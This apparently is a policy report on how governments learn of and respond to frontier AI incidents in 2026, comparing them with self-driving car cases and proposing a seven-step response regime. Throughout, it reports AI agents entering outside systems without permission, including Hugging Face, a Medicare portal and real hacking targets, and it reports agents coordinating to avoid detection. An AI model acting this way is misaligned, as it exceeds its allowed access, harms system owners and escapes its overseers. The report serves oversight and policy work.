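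Australia set tougher terms than Arizona, however. It refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on copyrighted work without paying, despite lobbying from both companies, and it planned to make data centers supply their own energy and limit their water use. The wish for investment also can't explain why officials were slow to act, because they didn't know about the incident for 83 days. But it may help explain why no law required OpenAI to tell them. Australian law already required firms to disclose intrusions into their systems within 72 hours, but it didn't require AI companies to disclose intrusions by their products.

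The review still recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage" over them. A company with staff and buildings in the country is easier to summon, inspect and fine. But the government also has more to lose by offending it, and the review's opening summary does not address that risk.

The data centers were still waiting for government clearance when the news broke, and that clearance was the closest thing Australia had to a permit. Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the New South Wales parliament who chairs an inquiry into data centers, said planners should consider the social harms of AI when making decisions. Refusing clearance would hurt OpenAI but would not change how the company tests its models.

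### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many more cases during the year. The cases differ mainly in who noticed the problem and how long it took others to learn of it.

| Incident | Who found it | When others learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | The hack was public before OpenAI identified its models as the cause | OpenAI's announcement, July 21 |
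| OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with posts | Outside researchers; OpenAI staff reportedly knew weeks earlier | Researchers' report, September 4; OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | OpenAI, by August 12 | Services Australia, September 10 |
| Claude models entered outside systems in four cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, in at least three cases | Anthropic's disclosures, July 30 to September 9 |
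| Two OpenAI incidents that the company rated critical | OpenAI, months afterward | OpenAI's disclosure, October 16 |

The wiki case is the clearest failure to disclose. DSEwiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known about the incident for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

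Researchers soon found traces of the agents on sites that OpenAI had not mentioned. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. On text-sharing sites they exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a cancer statistics question. They also exposed one person's access key to an FBI data service in a public log at Vanderbilt University (Fortune (2026)). Outsiders can sometimes investigate these incidents, but only where the agents left something in public, and the Medicare agent left its traces on a private server.

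On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers or users did not intend. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered another batch a month later, which brought the total to 19. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its records. Few companies have volunteered so much embarrassing material about themselves. But OpenAI still decides what to report under the framework, and the early cases give some reason to want someone else to make that decision.

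Anthropic's cases came from tests in which its staff asked Claude models to hack simulated targets. The staff told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September 2026 post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the targets were real, and found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported another case that is not among the four. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none.

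In nearly all of these cases, the public knows only what the company chose to search for and describe. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter raising this problem about the Hugging Face break-in. Outside audits had described agents running their own message board and coordinating to avoid detection, but the letter said OpenAI might have limited an independent audit of the incident.

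### What developers have to report

The main rules apply to the largest developers, which in California and New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", usually one involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
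| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident", on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

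California's definition has four parts. Theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

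The Medicare breach fits none of the four well. The model escaped its developer's control, but nobody was hurt. The agents at Hugging Face, which reportedly coordinated to avoid detection, come closer to fitting the deception clause, but OpenAI could still have argued that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased. OpenAI would have been the first to make that judgment, since nobody else had the records.

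EU law is broader as written. Companies that have signed its code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are expected to file a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and the Medicare model was internal and entered a computer in Australia.

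If each rule had applied and the reporting period had started on August 12, OpenAI's deadline would have been August 15 in New York, August 17 under the EU code and August 27 in California. Under any of them, the news would have come at least two weeks before September 10. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because every reporting period starts when the company finds out, which gives more time to a company that searches its records less carefully.

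California's maximum fine is less than OpenAI was spending on its review every two days, so it would do little to deter a company of that size. An EU fine of 3 percent of turnover would be hundreds of times larger. Cruise's experience suggests that losing a permit may matter more than even a large fine, but no frontier developer holds such a permit.

California keeps the incident reports confidential. Its emergency services office will publish anonymized summaries each year, starting in 2027, from which outsiders will probably learn about as much as they do from Tesla's redacted crash reports. But SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That is an advantage over a crash-reporting rule, since the Medicare model never left the company.

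Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its July 2026 summary *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, singles out the law's requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to a company's logs might find an incident the company had missed.

At the federal level, there are only voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31. The federal government also relied on voluntary safety assessments for self-driving cars, and most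 developers had not submitted one by late 2019. The six AI companies may well do better because the president is paying attention, but the accord has no penalty for a company that doesn't keep its commitments.

### Who can stop a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine one that refuses. It gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. They resemble the California DMV's powers, but the Commission does not approve models before release, so it has to build a case before acting, as NHTSA does.

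California's law relies on fines, and so will New York's. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that clause in later amendments.

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Neither that bill nor a separate one from six House members is law. The second bill would have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine the most powerful models, according to a report on both bills carried by Representative Lieu's office.

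For now, an American official who learned that a model was breaking into other companies' computers would have to either persuade its developer to stop it or go to court under laws written for human hackers. The DMV had more leverage when it asked Cruise to cut its fleet, because it could threaten the company's permit.

### Do the driving cases apply to AI?

The AI incidents most resemble the self-driving ones in that the company holds the evidence. OpenAI had the records of the Medicare breach, as Cruise had its crash video, and Australia had only an email from OpenAI. PM&C's review also says that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models do. If anything, the AI cases are worse, because Services Australia saw nothing, whereas San Francisco's police and firefighters saw Cruise's cars for themselves.

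Governments also compete for AI investment much as states competed for Uber. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that Anthropic's envoy, Jeff Bleich, told the October hearing that Australia could help set the terms of AI development or let others set them. Australia also has to consider the Trump administration, which has objected to Australian technology laws and called the country's plans for user safety "censorship". Arizona could suspend Uber without worrying about retaliation from the company's home state.

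Tesla's Autopilot is probably the best guide for AI, because neither has needed a permit that regulators could suspend. Cruise and Waymo did need permits, so they are poor models. NHTSA's main Autopilot investigation took 28 months to produce a recall, and an AI model may have several successors in that time.

A further objection is that AI crosses borders. A robotaxi in Phoenix can only hurt people in Phoenix, so Arizona has authority over any car that could harm its residents. Australia had no authority over a test that OpenAI ran for its own purposes, and could not have prevented it by refusing the company a data center. A European or Californian rule might still protect Australians if the developer changed its practices everywhere, as Waymo did after California's freeway order. But the developer could later reverse the change outside Europe or California, and a government that relies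 on another government's regulator has to accept that regulator's priorities.

Harm from AI is also harder to see and count. A crash leaves an injured person and a damaged car, whereas the Medicare breach left a few files on a server that nobody was watching. The Standing General Order worked because a crash is easy to define, and it still missed most of FSD's traffic violations. "Misalignment" is a much vaguer trigger for reporting. Regulators would also need a measure of use, like mileage, to interpret the incidents reported to them. OpenAI's review spanned billions of training and testing runs, so if the hundred-odd affected organizations all came from that review, there was about one for every tens of millions of runs. That low rate offers limited reassurance, because runs differ far more than miles do and a single run can reach a hospital or a bank.

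Finally, a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can download and run a copy that the developer cannot update or delete. Unlike Tesla's recall, an ordered recall of such a model would only stop new downloads from the developer's own site. This objection is decisive for models with published weights, but it doesn't apply to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The companies were running the models involved on systems they controlled, and could have stopped them at any time had they known what the models were doing.

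## What an incident-response system for frontier AI should contain

Frontier AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their models do, and no American regulator has clear power to make a company stop running a model. An incident-response system has to address both problems. The driving cases suggest seven steps: quick notice of incidents, a complete record, restrictions on part of a service, an independent investigation, written conditions for resuming service, a deadline for deciding whether every company needs new rules, and notice to other governments. A government could take all seven steps without licensing models before release, though most would require new laws.

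### Recent proposals and what they borrow

Most proposals start with reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse event reporting a critical first step and pointed to aviation as a model. In July 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill on reporting high-risk incidents to the federal government, according to the business news site PYMNTS. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

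Zaheed Kara's September 2026 paper for the think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, starts from the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Kara wants developers to report near misses as well as harm, including during training and internal testing, and independent investigators to examine the serious cases. Kara also recommends a trial of safe harbor, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

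The US government has so far relied on voluntary practices, which three agencies published in October 2026. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Medicare breach would fit this definition much better than California's.

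Many of these ideas come from aviation, where pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and they credit the aviation system with finding hazards that other sources missed. But when federal rail officials set up a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railroads joined. AI companies may be similarly reluctant to join, because they guard their technical secrets and have almost no unions to help run such a program.

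It is also hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to reporting, because aircraft and pilot training improved over the same decades. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that specialist investigators support aviation's public databases, while AI's databases have no similar support.

The evidence for mandatory reporting is somewhat better. In its Autopilot case, NHTSA relied far more on press accounts and the crash reports it required from companies than on drivers' complaints. Wei and Heim also cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10 percent, possibly because firms became more careful.

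According to Wei and Heim, few systems try both to punish and to learn, because a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes. AI therefore probably needs two reporting channels. A regulator would receive mandatory reports when a model enters an outside system or affects people there without permission. A body that cannot punish anyone would take confidential reports of near misses. Kara would make near-miss reports mandatory too, which would catch more of them, but officials would have to define a near miss precisely enough to enforce the rule.

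### Notice within a day

Cruise called its regulators the day after its crash but did not tell them that the car had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI waited 29 days and then emailed a public inbox. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

A reporting rule needs a trigger that the company can observe. California's rule mostly depends on injury or catastrophe, but a developer may not know whether anyone was hurt. It can usually tell from its own logs that a model entered a system, filed a form or sent a message without permission. The rule also has to be worded precisely. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers answered investigators with denials and confusing language, according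 to research that Wei and Heim cite. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem NHTSA had identified.

The developer should phone the owner of the affected system within two hours of identifying it, and the regulator within 24 hours of the first sign of trouble. Somebody has to answer the phone at any hour. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this as a single contact point for railroad accidents, environmental damage and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. AI incident reporting should avoid the fragmentation of cybersecurity reporting, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements.

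The first call need only cover which model was involved, what system it entered, when, and whether it is still running. That is enough for the system's owner to start closing a security hole. Companies will object that first impressions are often wrong, which was OpenAI's reason for waiting, so they should be free to correct honest mistakes later without a penalty.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also favors companies that don't look for incidents. Large developers should have to search their records for unauthorized outside access at least monthly and certify that they did. Outsiders also need a way to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

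### The complete record

Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the whole crash, but the DMV did not receive it until ten days after their first meeting. An omission is much easier to miss in an AI agent's logs, which can run to thousands of pages. After the Hugging Face break-in, U.S. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. The company had pointed him to its blog post, a conference presentation and outside researchers' reports.

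The law should list in advance what developers must keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. Sidhu and colleagues would add changes to the agent's permissions and records of who approved them. The regulator should get the files themselves within 72 hours of the first sign of an incident, because Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what footage Cruise showed on a video call. A named executive should sign a statement that the record is complete.

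The penalty for an omission, multiplied by the chance of discovery, has to exceed what a company gains by hiding something. Suppose an honest report would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and it sees a one-in-five chance of being caught if it omits something. Reporting honestly is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $50 million. At the same odds, California's maximum of $1 million deters only a company that expects to lose less than $200,000 by reporting. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a daily fine of 0.01 percent of that revenue would be $5 million, or $145 million for a 29-day delay.

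Heavy penalties may lead companies to write less down. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A missing log should therefore count as an omission and carry the same fine. In return, plaintiffs should not be able to use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company, though they could still prove the same facts in other ways. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery. The logs may also contain users' private data, so the regulator would need strict rules on who can read them.

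### Restrictions on part of a service

The DMV could order Waymo off the freeways without stopping the rest of its service, a choice it had lacked with Cruise. An AI regulator needs the same choice, and it has at least four things it could limit:

| Limit | What the regulator could order | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | No live internet access during training and testing | The Medicare breach |
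| Autonomy | A person approves each login, form or message to an outsider | Anthropic's test model, which filed 20 incomplete US visa applications |
| User groups | Only vetted customers can use a risky feature | A public product that helps users break into systems |
| Scale | A cap on how many agents run at once | The 17,000 posts on a German wiki |

The visa case shows why the limit on autonomy matters. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when the page failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. Nobody had hacked the model, and the real form was open to the public. An approval step would probably have stopped the model.

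Developers could fairly object that officials don't understand the systems well enough to choose the right limit, and that a bad choice would disrupt customers. The order should therefore expire after 30 days unless the regulator publishes evidence for keeping it, and the developer should be able to propose another limit that serves the same purpose. If a model has already found a way around its controls, the regulator should be able to stop that model completely, because it may get around a partial limit too.

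None of this works on models whose weights are public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a worm that changes strategy as it spreads between devices. In such a case, a regulator can do little more than collect reports from victims and warn others, which is one reason Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that covers open models.

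### An investigator with no duty to promote the industry

General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct, and outsiders could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed. Europe's rules have a similar weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that companies must investigate their own incidents, but that nothing specifically requires AI system providers to report the result. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes a proposal by two experts, Arnold and Llerena, for a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony.

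The main design choice is whether the investigator should also give orders. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) favors a single agency that could get whatever information it needed to find the cause, and then require companies to change their security. That would avoid the NTSB's problem of making recommendations that others don't act on. After the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, the board made 50 recommendations, and NTSB (2026) warned in February that a House bill would leave many of them out. Lawmakers met with the board and revised the bill in March, according to a later NTSB (2026) statement. The board's recommendations to Arizona and NHTSA after the Tempe crash have had less effect.

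Companies cooperate more readily with an investigator who cannot punish them, as Wei and Heim found in the NTSB's case. Investigation and regulation should probably stay separate, with the regulator required to answer each of the investigator's recommendations in public. NHTSA answered the NTSB within 90 days in 2020 but refused, so a duty to answer is not enough. A regulator that rejects a recommendation should also have to say what it will do about the same risk instead.

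The best objection to an AI board is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. The NTSB lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and an AI board could do the same while its own staff wrote the findings. Speed is a harder problem. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. An AI board should publish interim findings within 30 days, which is realistic if the developer has kept its logs.

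The board should not sit inside a department that buys or promotes AI. In October 2026 the White House assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how companies should report incidents to the government, according to Hoefer. The Pentagon uses AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success.

### Written return conditions

Waymo decided for itself in June 2026 that its freeway fix was good enough, and its cars were driving in closed lanes again by October. Under the three agencies' voluntary practices, AI developers should strengthen their controls before restarting a system, but they still judge for themselves whether they have done enough.

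Within seven days of imposing a restriction, the regulator should write down what the company must show and who will check it. One condition could be a test of the agent's behavior, which is much faster than testing cars. By the statistical rule for a fleet with no deaths, 30,000 test runs without an escape would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the agent escapes in fewer than one run in 10,000. But at that rate a billion runs could still include up to 100,000 escapes, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Agents may also behave differently in a test than in real work.

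The conditions should therefore mainly cover monitoring and containment, such as network blocks that work whatever the agent tries. An outside tester could stage 100 escapes without warning the company's monitoring staff and record how many the staff caught and how quickly.

The conditions should apply to the company's test environment and monitoring, which its next model will probably use too, because a developer might object that the current model will be obsolete before it passes. Regulators can also cause delay, so officials should have 14 days after the company submits its evidence to accept it or say what is missing.

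### A deadline for deciding on new rules

After the Tempe crash, Arizona suspended Uber and let every other company keep testing under the same rules. California took more than two years to close the gap in the DMV's powers that the Cruise case exposed. AI companies seem to have weaknesses in common at least as often as carmakers do. Matias and Zhang point out that soon after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

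Within 30 days of a serious incident, the regulator should ask every large developer whether it has the same weakness. Within 90 days it should choose between a binding rule, guidance and no change, and publish its reasons. It should also collect figures on how much each company's agents are used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that incident counts alone cannot separate a more harmful system from a more widely used one.

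A deadline for deciding could lead to a hasty rule based on one unusual case. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed. But a deadline doesn't force anyone to regulate. Officials could decide to change nothing if they had good reasons, and any emergency rule could expire after two years unless they renewed it.

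### Telling other governments

California's DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2026 it did not publicize its order against Waymo, even though the same cars could still carry passengers on freeways elsewhere. California's AI law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Allowing officials to share reports is weaker than requiring it, especially if their office would prefer to avoid attention.

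Within a day, the regulator should have to send the first report to every government, domestic or foreign, whose residents or systems the incident affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency has run a reporting system for nuclear incidents for decades, and generally requires countries to set up national reporting before they join it.

Early reports may describe unfixed security holes that a foreign government, or anyone who obtained a leaked copy, could exploit. Until the owner of the affected system has fixed them, the regulator can give the technical details only to that owner and tell other governments only the date, the model and the kind of incident.

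### A hospital break-in, hour by hour

In this invented example, a developer in California is testing an agent with internet access. The agent is supposed to find published statistics on waiting times, but instead it enters a server at a hospital in Ohio and overloads the database that shows laboratory results. The example does not cover the hospital's own duties under health privacy law.

| Time | What happens | Under a 72-hour rule | Under a 15-day rule | Under the seven steps |
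|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | Lab results vanish from the hospital's screens | Nobody knows why | Nobody knows why | Nobody knows why |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The hospital suspects ransomware and switches to paper | The hospital can disconnect its network | The same | The hospital can also call the incident line |
| Monday, noon | A monitor alerts the developer, and an engineer stops the agent | The developer can look for the owner | The same | The developer must also keep every log |
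| Monday, 6 p.m. | The engineer traces the server to the hospital | The developer can call but need not | The same | The developer must call the hospital by 8 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | A late result leads to a wrong dose, and a patient is injured | Only the hospital knows of the injury | The same | The hospital has had 12 hours to repair the database |
| Tuesday, noon | 24 hours have passed since the alert | No report is due | No report is due | The regulator has a report and can cut the internet access of the developer's test agents |
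| Thursday, noon | 72 hours have passed | The state learns of the break-in | No report is due | The full record is due, and investigators can start |
| Tuesday, noon, 15 days after the alert | | | The state learns of the break-in | The developer has had written return conditions for a week |

This is a favorable reading of the existing rules. In California and New York, loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. On Monday night the developer knows about the agent but not the patient. The hospital will soon learn about the patient without knowing about the agent, and unless one contacts the other, the developer may conclude that it has nothing to report. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would bring the report forward to noon on Tuesday, but only if the developer recognized the risk. The European definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote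 covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, which may not include a database that is working again by Wednesday.

Even when the state reports arrive, the officials who receive them can't restrict the agent. They can pass the news on, and they can pursue a fine if the developer was late.

The patient might still get hurt under the seven steps, because even after learning why its database failed, a hospital may need more than 12 hours to repair it safely. But its staff would know the cause was not ransomware, so they wouldn't have to spend the night looking for an attacker.

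The example depends heavily on the monitor catching the agent at noon on Monday. If it had missed the agent, the developer might not have noticed for weeks, just as OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. The hospital's call to the incident line would then matter most. Staff on the line could send the time of the intrusion and the server's address to every large developer, and each could search its logs for a connection. Kara recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would make this search much faster. Hospital reports would also cause false alarms, because ordinary criminals commit most hospital break-ins.

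### When the host does not want to act

A government that wants a developer's data centers could adopt all seven steps and then not use them. Arizona had the power for years to write testing rules but did not write them. Several safeguards would make inaction harder, though they have drawbacks.

#### Automatic triggers

Some restrictions can take effect automatically, as the CPUC's suspension of Cruise did once the DMV had suspended the company. If an AI developer missed the 72-hour deadline for its records, its test agents could lose internet access until the records arrived. If the same failure recurred within 90 days of a fix, the old restriction could return.

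Triggers of this kind should depend on simple facts, such as a missed deadline, rather than on a severity score. If developers filed 1,000 reports a year, 20 of them serious, a score that caught 18 of the serious ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would set off 67 restrictions, 49 of them unnecessary.

Automatic restrictions also give companies a reason to report less. Wei and Heim note that when state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, companies did not report thefts even if the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole then saw about 13 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty for hiding an incident must rise by $5 million for every extra $1 million that an honest report would cost. Past some point, shortening the restriction is better than raising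 the fine further.

#### Published reasons for doing nothing

If the regulator takes no action within 30 days of a serious report, it should have to publish its reasons. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and a duty to explain would make that avoidance more awkward. Writing the explanations would take staff time and might produce many identical letters. Officials would also need an exception for unfixed security holes. The exception in California's law (text on Counsel Stack) keeps both trade secrets and cybersecurity details out of the state's public summaries. A reluctant office could use an exception that broad to leave out most of what went wrong.

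Employees should be able to go straight to the independent investigator, because they can reveal what the official reasons omit. OpenAI staff reportedly knew about the wiki incident for weeks before outsiders found it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general.

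#### Petitions and courts

MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reported that a coalition of AI policy groups had sent the administration a letter asking for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter had no legal force. NHTSA's petition process gives outsiders more power, and a single petition led the agency to open a file on Tesla's robotaxis. An AI regulator should accept petitions from owners of affected systems, other governments and researchers, and should grant or refuse each within 30 days. Rivals will sometimes file petitions to harass each other, so petitioners should have to provide some evidence and disclose who is paying them.

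If the regulator ignores a petition, the petitioner should be able to ask a court to order a reply. It makes sense to limit judges mostly to checking whether a deadline has passed, since they are badly placed to decide questions such as whether an agent needs internet access. Victims could also sue the developer directly, but existing law gives them few grounds to do so. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no private right of action. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law in the United States requires intentional access, which is hard to show when a model acted alone.

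Lawsuits would be slow, and fear of them would make companies less candid and officials more defensive. A right to sue is most useful when the developer hid the incident, because victims who can claim damages have a reason to investigate, while a regulator friendly to the developer may not.

All of these safeguards would fail if the legislature cut the regulator's budget. A levy on large developers could pay for the investigators instead, but a board funded by the industry has some reason to want the industry to grow. Fixing the levy by law for several years, and basing it on the number of agents a company runs rather than its profits, would reduce that problem but not remove it.
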